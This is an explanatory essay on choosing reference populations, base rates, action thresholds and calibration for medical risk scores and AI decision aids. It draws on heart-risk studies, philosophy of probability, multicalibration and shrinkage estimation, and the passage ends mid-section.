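# Which population should an AI decision aid's risk judgments reflect?

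## What a risk judgment contains and where a population enters it

A decision aid is a system that gives a person or a professional an estimate of risk or a recommendation. The term covers both a heart-disease score with ten inputs and a chatbot that answers a question about chest pain. Either way, the frequency of some harm among other cases serves as the probability for the person in question. Those cases are the reference class, and the wider group of people they come from is the reference population. Everyone belongs to many possible reference classes, and the frequency of the harm differs among them.

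A 68-year-old Californian with no history of heart disease might ask how likely a heart attack or stroke is in the next ten years. PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association introduced in 2023, estimates this probability from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other measurements. For this person, the estimate might be 8.6%. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike et al., 2025) checked the equations against ten years of records for 193,885 members of a Californian health plan who had not recently filled a prescription for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when the ten years began. Of the people with estimates between 7.5% and 10%, 8.1% had a heart attack or stroke during that time. Of those in the same band who never filled a statin prescription during the ten years, 13.5% did.

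Both figures are answers to the question. The 8.1% is the frequency among people with similar scores who lived as such people usually do, which for most of them included taking a statin at some point. The 13.5% is closer to the risk without the drug, which is what someone deciding about a statin wants to know. It is an imperfect estimate because nobody assigned the drug at random, and because people who had a heart attack before any statin prescription counted as untreated, which raises the untreated rate. These flaws do not make the 8.1% an estimate of the risk without a statin.

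### The probability and the threshold

Even if the Californian settles on a risk of 8.1%, that doesn't determine whether to take a statin. A risk judgment that ends in advice combines a probability of harm with an action threshold, the probability above which the system recommends acting. Two clinicians can agree on the probability of an emergency and still give different advice because they weigh a missed emergency against a needless hospital visit differently. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) make this point about doctors in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, then extend it to chatbots.

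The threshold follows from the stakes by a short argument, which Pauker and Kassirer brought into medicine in 1975. Let p be the probability that the person has the disease, or will suffer the harm if nobody acts. There are four possible outcomes, and each has some value to the person. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited*, U1 is the value of acting when action was needed, U2 of acting needlessly, U3 of failing to act when action was needed, and U4 of rightly leaving things alone. The expected values of the two choices are then:

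- acting: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2
- not acting: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Call U1 − U3 the benefit of acting when needed, B, and U4 − U2 the harm of acting needlessly, H. Acting has the higher expected value when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

If B is nine times H, the threshold is 10%. At that probability, there are nine needless interventions for every needed one, and the total harm of the nine equals the benefit of the one.

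Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give an example of where such a ratio might come from. A drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes a serious side effect, as bad as a heart attack, in 1% of the people who take it. Among 1,000 people who would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug spares 100 and harms 10, a net benefit of 90. Among 1,000 people who would not, it harms 10. So B is nine times H and the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks instead, the threshold would fall to 5%, although nobody's risk of a heart attack would have changed.

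Clinicians reason this way without doing the algebra. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat a possible case of malaria at a fairly low probability, because the disease kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, argue against deriving the threshold from the data. Their example is ADNEX, a score for the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They estimate that 95 in 100 women with an undetected cancer die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15 in 100 whose cancer is detected and treated, and that needless surgery seriously harms 5 in 100. The benefit of treating a cancer, B, is therefore 80, the harm of needless surgery, H, is 5, and the threshold is 5/85, about 6%.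 Minimising the number of wrong classifications in their dataset would instead have given a threshold of 31%.

At a threshold of 6%, the score has a sensitivity of 98% (the share of cancers it flags) and a specificity of 61% (the share of benign tumours it leaves unflagged). At 31%, sensitivity is 88% and specificity is 85%. In the paper's data, 41% of the women had cancer, so among 1,000 such women, raising the threshold from 6% to 31% would miss about 41 more cancers and spare about 142 women an unneeded operation. That is roughly three and a half operations avoided per additional missed cancer, whereas the paper estimates that detecting one cancer is worth sixteen unneeded operations. Counting errors treats a missed cancer and an unneeded operation as equally bad, which almost no patient would accept.

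Experts also disagree about the stakes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians from several countries put reasonable risk thresholds for the same ovarian surgery anywhere from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses the 5% threshold accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each needed one, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts up to three for every two needed. A woman with an estimated risk of 20% would get advanced surgery from the first surgeon and conservative surgery from the second, even if they agreed on every fact of her case.

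### How the base rate changes the probability

The probability depends on a population through the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in that population before anyone considers anything particular about the person. The base rate is the starting point, or prior, in Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

A person tests positive for a disease on a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the base rate is 1%, then 10 of every 1,000 people have the disease, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 without it, 99 also test positive. The probability of disease given a positive result is therefore 9/108, about 8%. If the base rate is 20%, then 180 of the 200 people with the disease test positive, and so do 80 of the 800 without it. The probability is then 180/260, about 69%.

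A positive result is nine times as likely in someone with the disease (90%) as in someone without it (10%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by nine, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99 (about 8%), and odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4 (about 69%). Because the result multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases, the difference between 8% and 69% comes entirely from the population.

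The first person's risk is just below the 10% threshold given above, and the second's is far above it. They have the same test result and the same view of how bad it would be to miss the disease, but the right advice is for the first to wait and the second to act. A patient who walks into a general clinic and one whom a specialist has already identified as a likely case can differ in this way. A system that does not know which of them it is advising has to assume a base rate, and that assumption may affect the advice more than the test result does.

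### Ranking people correctly and still being wrong

Researchers judge risk scores by two easily confused properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the c statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome was given a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the outcome.

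Suppose a score predicts a heart attack risk of 8% for one group of 100 people, 16% for a second and 32% for a third, and that 4, 8 and 16 people in these groups go on to have heart attacks. The score ranks the groups correctly, but each prediction is double the true risk. With a 10% threshold for the drug, the middle group would be treated because their predicted risk is 16%, when they should not be, because their true risk is 8%. Halving every prediction would correct the error without changing the c statistic, so a good c statistic cannot reveal this kind of error.

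Something similar happened with American heart scores. Before PREVENT, doctors used the Pooled Cohort Equations, which date from 2013. Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, compared the two scores in 6,098 adults. The scores ranked people about equally well, with c statistics of 0.730 for the older score and 0.727 for PREVENT. But the older score predicted between about 1.6 and 2 times as many events as occurred, depending on the risk category, while PREVENT's predictions were much closer to the actual number. Such an error can change how many people are treated. In an earlier British comparison, reported by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) in *Calibration*, a score that overestimated risk would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment at a 20% threshold. A well-calibrated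 score would select 110, although it ranked people very slightly worse.

Whether a risk score is well calibrated depends on the population it is applied to. In the Californian records, people with a predicted risk of 7.5% to 10% on the older American score had an observed rate of 4.5%, about half what was predicted. Among those in that band who never took a statin, the rate was 8.3%, almost exactly as predicted. In that band, the same equations were badly calibrated for the whole group but well calibrated for people who never took a statin, so the first result alone doesn't show that the score was simply wrong.

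A threshold can also change to offset a calibration error, even if no one's values have changed. American guidelines used to recommend a statin at 7.5% on the older score. The 2026 guideline recommends one at 5% on PREVENT, and Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, describe the thresholds as new and lower. But if the older score's predictions were 1.6 to 2 times the observed risk, its 7.5% corresponded to an observed risk of heart attack and stroke of roughly 4% to 5%, close to the new threshold. In the cohort that Murphy and colleagues studied, the share of people for whom the guidelines recommend a statin fell slightly, from 55.2% to 50.4%.

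### Four places where a population enters

A population affects the probability in a risk judgment through the training data and the characteristics on which the estimate is conditioned. It also affects the advice based on that probability, through the threshold and the group of users covered by a single policy.

A system can learn only the frequencies in its training data. The Pooled Cohort Equations draw on about 25,000 people from older studies, while PREVENT draws on about three million people from more recent records, many of them presumably on modern preventive treatment. A score built where a disease is common tends to overestimate risk where the disease is rare. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the reporting standard for medical prediction models, therefore says that training data should ideally represent the people on whom doctors will use the model.

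Even with the data settled, someone has to choose which characteristics make two people count as alike. Among people whom PREVENT placed below 3%, Murphy and colleagues found an event rate of 0.9% in those whose scans showed no calcium in the coronary arteries and 7.0% in those with a high calcium score. A single low-risk group had therefore contained subgroups on both sides of the 5% threshold. Marshall, Wolfe and McKevitt (2018), in *People like you?*, interviewed 24 people with high blood pressure in South London, and about half doubted that a risk chart for "100 people who are similar to you" could apply to them. One man, who said his father had lived to 120, thought his family history should count for far more. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem, because a person has indefinitely many characteristics and the data do not settle which should define the group.

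The threshold reflects a population because H and B are harms and benefits to particular people. For statins, the evidence comes from trial participants. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), benefit outweighed potential harm in trials where at least 3% of participants would have an event within ten years. This finding describes an average, and a patient who dreads side effects may have a higher H than the average participant. Harm also depends on circumstances. Wynants and colleagues point out that a false alarm does more harm where waiting lists for specialists are long, because it delays care for someone who needs it. They also observe that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and that the patients' valuations ultimately matter more.

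Finally, someone decides how many people will share a single threshold. This is separate from whose values went into it. A 10% threshold for ovarian surgery might match the average patient's priorities perfectly and still give the wrong advice to a woman with a 20% risk who would accept advanced surgery only above 40%. Guidelines sometimes leave room for individual preferences. Under the American guideline, a statin is reasonable at a risk between 3% and 5% after the clinician and patient have discussed it. A chatbot with population-level caution leaves no such room, because it applies the same level of caution to every user, whatever their circumstances or preferences. Yamin and colleagues note that a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, a public-health payer, and an anxious parent at midnight might reasonably want different trade-offs from the same system.

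## The reference class problem and whether individual risk exists

The South London man who wanted his father's long life to count for more was raising an old objection. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn observed that any person or event has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the problem in its standard form in 1949. To give the probability of a single future event, one must first put the event in a reference class, and the probability depends on the class chosen.

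A case about gatecrashers shows how much a person's probability can depend on the reference class. L. Jonathan Cohen devised it in 1977, and Renée Bolinger gave it the following form in 2020. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 of them paid. Ten of the thousand are former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid. Three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there. The probability that he did not pay is 0.99 if his reference class is everyone at the rodeo, 0.33 if it is the Canadians, and 0.1 if it is the former scouts. All three frequencies are correct. A steward who ejects anyone more likely than not to have sneaked in would eject Alfred if he used the figure for the whole crowd, but not if he used either of the others.

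(The totals happen to give Alfred away. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the three frequencies would be practically the same and nothing would follow about him.)

### Two rules for choosing the class

Reichenbach's own answer was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible when one class sits inside another. For example, a doctor who has seen a lot of calcium on a patient's heart scan should not keep quoting the event rate for everyone with a low PREVENT score.

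Two of Alfred's classes, the former scouts and the Canadians, overlap, but neither contains the other. Both are narrower than the crowd, so the rule excludes the crowd's frequency of 0.99, but it doesn't settle whether to use the scouts' 0.1 or the Canadians' 0.33. The 	class of Canadian former scouts is narrower still, but it contains only Alfred and so has no statistics. Choosing the smaller group would favour the Canadians, but a frequency among three people is hardly reliable, and the rule sets no minimum size.

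Overlapping reference classes are common. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be his failure rate in his other exams, or it could be the failure rate of other students in statistics. The first rate might be 5% and the second 40%. The first doesn't account for how hard the statistics exam is, and the second doesn't account for Karl's ability. Dawid notes that both kinds of record can in principle be combined, but that doing so relies on advanced mathematics and is very hard in practice.

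Narrowing a class can also be pointless. Heart patients born on a Tuesday are a narrower class than heart patients, but any difference in their frequency of heart attacks is presumably an accident. In the 1970s, the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class to which the case belongs. A class is homogeneous if no further attribute would divide it into parts with different frequencies. Under this rule, heart patients would not be divided by the day of the week they were born, because doing so makes no real difference to the frequency of heart attacks.

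Nobody can tell from finite data that a class is homogeneous, only that they haven't found an attribute that divides it. People with low PREVENT scores might have looked homogeneous until someone compared their heart scans.

The search for further attributes may also have no natural end. Dawid asks whether the frequency of death within a year among people who match a man called Sam would stabilize as the match became closer. He finds little evidence that it would, and such evidence would be hard to collect because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. Even a coin toss might be predictable to someone who knew the position and momentum of every molecule involved, which would make its probability 0 or 1. Dawid suspects that nobody meant to include such information, and that the coin's probability may be stable at a more ordinary level of detail. But it is unclear what that level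 is, and a stable probability for coins would not show that Sam's risk of death is stable.

### Other meanings of probability

Both rules treat a probability as a frequency in a class, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main alternative interpretations have their own versions of the problem. The classical interpretation defines a probability as the number of favourable outcomes divided by the number of equally possible ones, so it requires a list of outcomes. As Dawid points out, two coin tosses have three outcomes if one counts heads (none, one or two) and four if the order matters. The probability of two heads is therefore 1/3 or 1/4, and the classical theory gives no rule for choosing between the lists. The logical interpretation defines a probability as how strongly evidence supports a claim, so the probability changes with the evidence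 used. The propensity interpretation defines it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so someone has to decide what counts as part of the set-up.

The subjective interpretation treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. If degrees of belief only have to be consistent with one another, there is no reference class to choose, but almost any belief is allowed. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, notes that someone could then be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they were 1% sure that it won't. If degrees of belief must also fit observed frequencies, the person has to choose which frequencies, and the reference class problem returns. Hájek calls interpretations that escape the problem "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why anyone should be guided by a probability.

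*The reference class problem is your problem too* separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what Alfred's probability of not having paid really is. Hájek answers that this question is incomplete, because a probability always relates an outcome to a condition. Alfred has one probability given that he is a former scout and another given that he is Canadian, and the two do not conflict. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities someone should rely on, and Hájek concedes that it remains. This is the problem that matters to a steward, a doctor or the designer of a decision aid.

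### A patient's risk as a degree of belief

*The Risk GP Model* (Fuller and Flores, 2015) describes two steps that doctors usually take to apply a study's results to a patient. They first generalise a frequency from the people in the study to a wider target population, then turn that frequency into a probability for one patient. For instance, about 25% of untreated women with 19 points on the Framingham scale, an older American heart score, develop cardiovascular disease within ten years, so a doctor tells a woman with 19 points that her risk is 25%. Each step needs assumptions that doctors often have little evidence for. In the second step, the doctor treats the woman as a random draw from the target population.

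According to Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, evidence-based medicine treats a patient's risk, such as the woman's 25%, as a propensity, a physical property of the patient that a drug can lower. He raises three difficulties for this view. First, heart attacks may result from biological mechanisms that involve no chance, in which case patients have no such propensities. Second, if patients do have them, they may vary so much that the average is a poor guide to most people. Third, studies do not measure propensities. One can learn the propensities of a hundred-sided die by examining it, but a medical study is more like counting the colours of the balls in an urn, which reveals nothing specific about the ball in one's hand. *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism*, a paper on distributing chances of survival, makes a similar objection and favours interpreting medical risks as group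 frequencies.

Fuller proposes to read individual risks as credences, or degrees of belief, instead. If 3% of a population have a heart attack within ten years, a doctor who knows only this should be 3% confident that a patient from that population will have one. If the figure with a statin is 2%, the doctor should be 2% confident for a patient who takes it. This reading commits the doctor to less than the usual one does. A drop from 3 heart attacks per 100 people to 2 could mean that the drug prevented one and caused none, or that it prevented three and caused two, and the doctor's credences are the same in both cases.

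Devanesan replies that Fuller has reinterpreted the number without explaining how to choose it. A woman from the 3% population may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and the frequency of heart attacks differs among those groups. A doctor who knew nothing else about her could reasonably settle on 3%, but in practice the doctor knows more and has no frequency for people who share everything known about her.

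Fuller suggests in a footnote that the doctor can use the 3% as a prior and update it on further evidence. This is only a partial answer, because the doctor must also know how the further facts combine. Suppose that diabetes and smoking each double the odds of a heart attack. If their effects multiply, the woman's odds rise from 3:97 to 12:97, a risk of about 11%. If they do their damage in the same way, so that having both is no worse than having one, her odds rise only to 6:97, a risk of about 6%. If the threshold for treatment is 10%, she should take the drug in the first case but not in the second.

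Devanesan makes the same point about a patient taking two drugs whose separate effects are known but whose interaction is not. He concludes that a doctor could not rationally adopt any credence in that case. This seems too strong, because the patient still has to decide whether to keep taking both drugs, and even a wide range of probabilities may be enough for that decision. His constructive suggestion is better. He recommends building a model of what causes the outcome, using the group frequencies as evidence, and taking the patient's probability from the model. For the smoker with diabetes, this would mean finding out how the two kinds of damage interact. That would give a reason for preferring 6% or 11%, though it would still take judgment to choose which causes to include.

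### Whether a patient has a risk of their own

Fuller leaves open whether patients have propensities of their own. Ralph Stern, a physician at the University of Michigan, denies that they have any such thing as an individual risk, with one exception. The argument of Stern (2012), in *Individual Risk*, goes roughly like this:

1. A patient either has the outcome or does not, so nobody can measure a risk in a single patient.
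2. The only risk that anyone can measure is the frequency in a group of patients like this one.
3. Every patient belongs to many such groups, and their frequencies differ.
4. Nothing makes one of these groups the right one.
5. So the patient has no unique, true risk.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Evidence for the third comes from a comparison that Lemeshow and colleagues published in 1995, described in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010). They applied two scores for the risk of dying in hospital, APACHE II and MPM II, to 11,320 intensive-care patients. The scores had similar calibration and discrimination, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. Yet their predictions differed by 10 to 20 points for 19.1% of patients, and by more than 20 points for another 19.8%. The scores used 12 and 13 risk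 factors but shared only three, so they sorted the same patients into quite different classes.

Stern supports the fourth premise with an example in which three of six patients will have some event. A score divides the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine ways to do this, since the high-risk group can contain any two of the three patients who have the event and any one of the three who do not. All nine scores have identical calibration and discrimination, but no patient is in the same group under all of them. Each patient who has the event is in the high-risk group under six of the nine scores, and each of the others is in it under three.

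Mendelian inheritance is the exception. If both parents carry one copy of a gene for a recessive disease, each child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two copies, and the parents' diet or income makes no difference. Children of two carriers are the kind of homogeneous class that Salmon was looking for. Stern thinks Mendelian probabilities are probably the only true risks in medicine. In the rest of medicine, he says, including every known and unknown risk factor would separate patients better but would still not produce true risks.

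Even if all four premises are right, the conclusion does not quite follow. The premises show that nobody could identify a patient's true risk, but one could still exist. Stern adds that there is no scientific reason to believe in it. That is a good reason to leave true risks out of medicine, but it does not prove that they do not exist. The difference hardly matters for a decision aid, because nobody can identify the true risk either way.

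Stern's practical advice is more doubtful. He seems right that doctors should not present a calculated figure as a patient's own risk or base a decision on it alone. But he also suggests relying on clinically important subgroups, for instance by treating high blood pressure mainly according to blood pressure itself. People with a given blood pressure are also a reference class. Using that class may be simpler than using a score with ten inputs, but it still requires choosing a reference class, and it ignores more of what the doctor knows.

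Dawid also denies that objective individual risks exist, but he offers doctors "individualized" risks instead, which he considers extremely helpful. An individualized risk is the frequency in a group that matches a person on a chosen list of attributes, such as age, sex and smoking. Someone who thinks of probability as frequency could treat this figure as the person's individual risk only if they believed that the list captured every relevant characteristic. Someone who thinks of probability as degree of belief could do so only if they knew nothing else relevant about the person or the others in the group. Neither condition is fully realistic, so an individualized risk is always relative to the attributes on the list.

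He then starts instead with forecasts for individuals and asks how far group frequencies constrain them. In a place where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is right on average but fails when checked only on odd-numbered days, because it rains on all of them or none of them. Dawid's strictest test checks forecasts on every subset of days that could be picked out in advance from the information available to the forecaster. He shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass, their forecasts must become practically identical in the long run.

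This result is remarkable because it derives nearly unique individual forecasts from group frequencies alone, but it has two serious limits. First, the forecasts are unique only relative to a body of information, so a forecaster who also knows the wind speed can pass the same kind of test with different numbers. Second, they are unique only in the long run. Changing the forecasts for the first thousand people would not change the test's outcome, so Sam's forecast could still be anything.

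Dawid would form a personal probability from everything he knows about a case, and invite others to trust it if his past forecasts have matched the observed frequencies. He accepts that leaving information out can be worthwhile, because forecasts based on a few simple attributes are easier to match to the frequencies, though they are less sharp.

### Whether the problem matters if no true risk exists

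In 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid notes that the figure apparently came from the website of a genetic-testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Was she right to think of it as her own risk? Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, answers that she was, provided she understood that the risk depended on a model. ("Up to" suggests the top of a range, so it may have been a poor model for her, but that is a separate complaint.)

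According to Höltgen, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which describes a situation in a simplified way and turns the description into a number. Even the standard odds at roulette depend on a method. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the wheel better than those odds do, and used it successfully in casinos. If every probability depends on a method, no reference class gives the one true probability. A method is useful when its predictions are calibrated on a set of cases that someone cares about. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated when they add up to the number of events that occur in that set.

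Höltgen uses the example of an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day causes one unit of annoyance and getting caught in the rain without it causes three, so the threshold for carrying it is a forecast of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If the forecasts above 25% add up to the number of rainy days among those days, and the forecasts below 25% do the same, the owner can work out the total annoyance in advance without knowing which days it will rain. If the forecasts add up correctly in this way for every possible threshold, 25% also gives the lowest total annoyance. This reasoning doesn't require a true probability of rain on a particular day. Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem", since people can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the sets that interest them.

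A person's purpose rules out some reference classes, but it doesn't always leave only one. The Californian deciding about a statin needs the frequency among people who go without it. But purpose gives no reason to prefer APACHE II or MPM II, since both predict the same outcome for the same patients. People's purposes also differ. A hospital may be satisfied if the predicted deaths across its wards add up to the right total, but that doesn't help a patient whose own prediction is far too low.

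Höltgen acknowledges that calibration is too much to hope for on a set as small as a single choice of breast cancer treatment. He thinks a method's good record still gives some reason to believe its next prediction, and that more risk aversion may be sensible when the stakes are high and the decisions are few.

### How making many predictions helps

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) proves that nobody has to accept two equally good models that treat a large part of the population differently. If two models often disagree substantially, the people they disagree about form a reference class that can be used to show that at least one model is wrong and to improve it. The arbitrariness in each prediction therefore need not add up when a decision aid assesses thousands of people, because having many predictions to compare makes the problem easier.

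The argument builds on multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. Take a collection of reference classes, which may overlap. A model is multicalibrated for the collection if, in every class S that belongs to it,

|average prediction in S − observed frequency in S| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The collection can include classes that depend on the model's own output, such as everyone to whom it gives a 20% risk. Ordinary calibration checks only classes of that kind.

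A multicalibrated model can match the frequencies among the scouts, among the Canadians and in the whole crowd, so a modeller does not have to choose between the two groups. But multicalibration does not determine Alfred's probability. In the version of the story with eleven payers, a model could assign him any probability from 0 to 1 and still match all three frequencies exactly, as long as its predictions for the other attendees compensated.

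Different multicalibrated models can therefore disagree, and this is where reconciliation comes in. In outline, the procedure for two models A and B is:

1. Find the people for whom the predictions of A and B differ by more than a chosen tolerance. If there are few of them, stop.
2. Divide these people into those for whom A predicts the higher risk and those for whom B does. Take the larger group.
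3. Compare each model's average prediction for this group with the observed frequency. The two averages differ by more than the tolerance, so the frequency cannot be close to both.
4. Take the model that is further off and shift all its predictions for the group by its average error. Go back to step 1.

Suppose that the group in step 2 is a fifth of the population. For everyone in it, A predicts 30% and B predicts 10%, and 22% of them turn out to have the outcome. A is 8 points too high and B is 12 points too low, so the procedure adds 12 points to B's predictions. This improves B's squared error, which is the average of (f − y)², where f is the prediction and y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. When predictions for a group are too low by d on average, adding d to each of them changes the squared error within the group by

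2d × average(f − y) + d² = −2d² + d² = −d².

In the example, d is 0.12 and the group is a fifth of the population, so B's overall squared error falls by 0.2 × 0.12², or 0.00288. The models now differ by 8 points in this group. If the tolerance is 5 points, another round lowers A's predictions for the group by 8 points, which reduces A's overall squared error by 0.2 × 0.08², or 0.00128. Both models then predict 22% for the group.

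The process must end because squared error cannot fall below zero. If the models differ by more than 10 points for at least 10% of people, the larger group contains at least 5% of people, and one of the models is off by at least 5 points there. Each round therefore reduces one model's squared error by at least 0.05 × 0.05², or 0.000125. If both models start with a squared error of 0.1, their errors total 0.2, so there can be at most 1,600 rounds. The process also needs only a modest amount of data. Roth and colleagues show that the amount depends on how closely the models must agree and does not grow with the complexity of the models or the number of attributes recorded for each person.

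This weakens, for whole populations, Stern's fourth premise that if two models are accurate, their estimates are equally valid. APACHE II and MPM II differed by at least 10 points for 38.9% of patients. So in some group of at least 19% of the patients, more than 2,000 people, one of the scores was off by 5 points or more on average. Both scores could look well calibrated overall because nobody had checked that group. A hospital that checked it could correct at least one of them, and would have no reason to keep using the uncorrected version.

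Researchers keep finding equally accurate models that disagree. Roth and colleagues explain that this happens when everyone must choose from a fixed family of models, such as decision trees of limited depth. Reconciling the disagreeing models can produce a model outside that family.

### The single case and the people missing from the data

The models are guaranteed to agree, but they may agree on an estimate far from the truth. Roth and colleagues compare two worlds where a forecaster knows only each day's date. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. The records of rain would look the same in both, and two forecasters who always said 50% would have no disagreement to reconcile. Similarly, the 22% that A and B settled on could be an average of 4% for half the group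 and 40% for the other half. With a 10% threshold, the decision aid would then advise action for everyone in the group, including the half who didn't need it. The error would be exposed only by another model that distinguished between the two halves.

The guarantee also does not cover everyone. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They admit they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. But because few people are like him, it is practical for an institution to treat them differently, for instance by referring them to a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is more favourable to them, though this would not settle what their risk is. Stern objects to a similar policy, always using the highest of several risk estimates, because it makes too many people appear to be at above-average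 risk. This objection is much weaker when the policy applies to 1% of people than when it applies to the 39% whose intensive-care scores were at least 10 points apart.

The problem is worse for people who are missing from the data, because reconciliation assumes that the two sides accept the same data and guarantees agreement only across the population those data represent. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that if the sample does not match the real population, there may be many people like Kasey. If a group makes up 1% of the records but 20% of the people who use a decision aid, two models could agree on 99% of the records and still disagree about one user in five.

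Past calibration is limited as evidence in the same way. Höltgen calculates that if a method's predictions are off by 20 points on average across a population, fewer than 1 in 200 possible samples of 500 people from that population would show an average error below 5 points. A good result in such a sample is therefore strong evidence that the method works for the population, but no evidence that it works for people the sample could not have included. Two models might agree perfectly about those people and both be wrong, and no recorded outcomes would reveal the error.

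## Narrowing the comparison group and the danger of overfitting

Almost everyone appears in the records, but many people belong to groups with little data. Suppose that 6 of the 40 patients at a clinic had some harmful event last year, a rate of 15%, while the rate across the region was 8%. The clinic's patients are the more relevant comparison group for a new patient there, since people who share a clinic often share a neighbourhood and a way of life. But the clinic's rate is based on only six events. Even if its underlying rate were also 8%, six or more of its 40 patients would have such an event in about one year out of ten.

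Statisticians describe this trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Bias is how far an estimate would be from the truth on average if someone could collect the data many times over. Variance is how much the estimate would differ from one collection to the next. Together they determine how wrong the estimate is likely to be:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the clinic's underlying rate is 12%. The regional rate of 8% hardly varies, because it comes from so many people, but it is 4 points too low, so its expected squared error is 4², or 16. The clinic's own frequency is right on average, so its expected squared error is just its variance, which with 40 patients is 12 × 88/40, or 26.4. The regional rate is therefore the better estimate, even though it comes from a less relevant group. The clinic's own frequency would be better only if the clinic had more than 66 patients.

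Treating the whole gap between 15% and 8% as a fact about the clinic risks overfitting. Overfitting means fitting an estimate or a model to chance patterns in its sample, which makes it worse at predicting new cases.

### How far to shrink an estimate

Nobody has to choose between the two rates. Shrinkage pulls the small group's frequency towards the wider one by treating the wider rate as if it were a number of extra patients, m:

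estimate = (events in the small group + m × wider rate) / (patients in the small group + m)

If the regional rate counts as 200 patients, it contributes 16 events, and the estimate is 22/240, or 9.2%. If it counts as 20 patients, it contributes 1.6 events, and the estimate is 7.6/60, or 12.7%. With an action threshold of 10%, the new patient should wait under the first estimate and act under the second. When the clinic's underlying rate is 12%, the expected squared errors of the first and second estimates are 11.8 and 13.5, both lower than those of the regional rate (16) and the clinic's own frequency (26.4).

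The right weight depends on how much underlying rates differ between clinics. If they are nearly the same everywhere, an unusual frequency at one clinic is probably chance, and the wider rate should count for a lot. In a standard model, the wider rate should count as m patients, where m is about r(1 − r)/s² − 1, r is the wider rate, and s is the standard deviation of the clinics' underlying rates. Counting the regional rate as 200 patients is right if s is about 1.9 percentage points, and counting it as 20 is right if s is about 5.9.

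Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2019) measured this spread across 392 British general practices with 3.6 million patients. They started from QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, and added a term for each practice. The standard deviation of these terms was about 0.17, so a practice one standard deviation above average had about 19% more events than its patients' characteristics predicted. In data simulated without any real differences between practices, the standard deviation was only about 0.01, so chance explains very little of the variation.

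If the clinics in the example varied this much, s would be about 1.3 points, the regional rate should be given the weight of more than 400 patients, and the new patient's estimate would be 8.6%. But the average practice in the study had 9,262 patients, and a clinic of that size could rely mostly on its own record.

Adding the practice terms gave patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10% new risks mostly between 7.2% and 13.7%. But a practice can have a high rate because its patients are sicker or because its staff record illness more thoroughly, and only the first is a reason to give a patient a higher risk. Recording did vary between practices, and the share of patients without a recorded body mass index ranged from about 19% in some to 60% in others.

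### Scores that look stable and predictions that are not

Repeatedly dividing even a large dataset soon leaves few people in each group. GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments, recorded 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would divide the patients into 1,024 groups, averaging about 40 patients (the size of the example clinic) and fewer than three deaths each.

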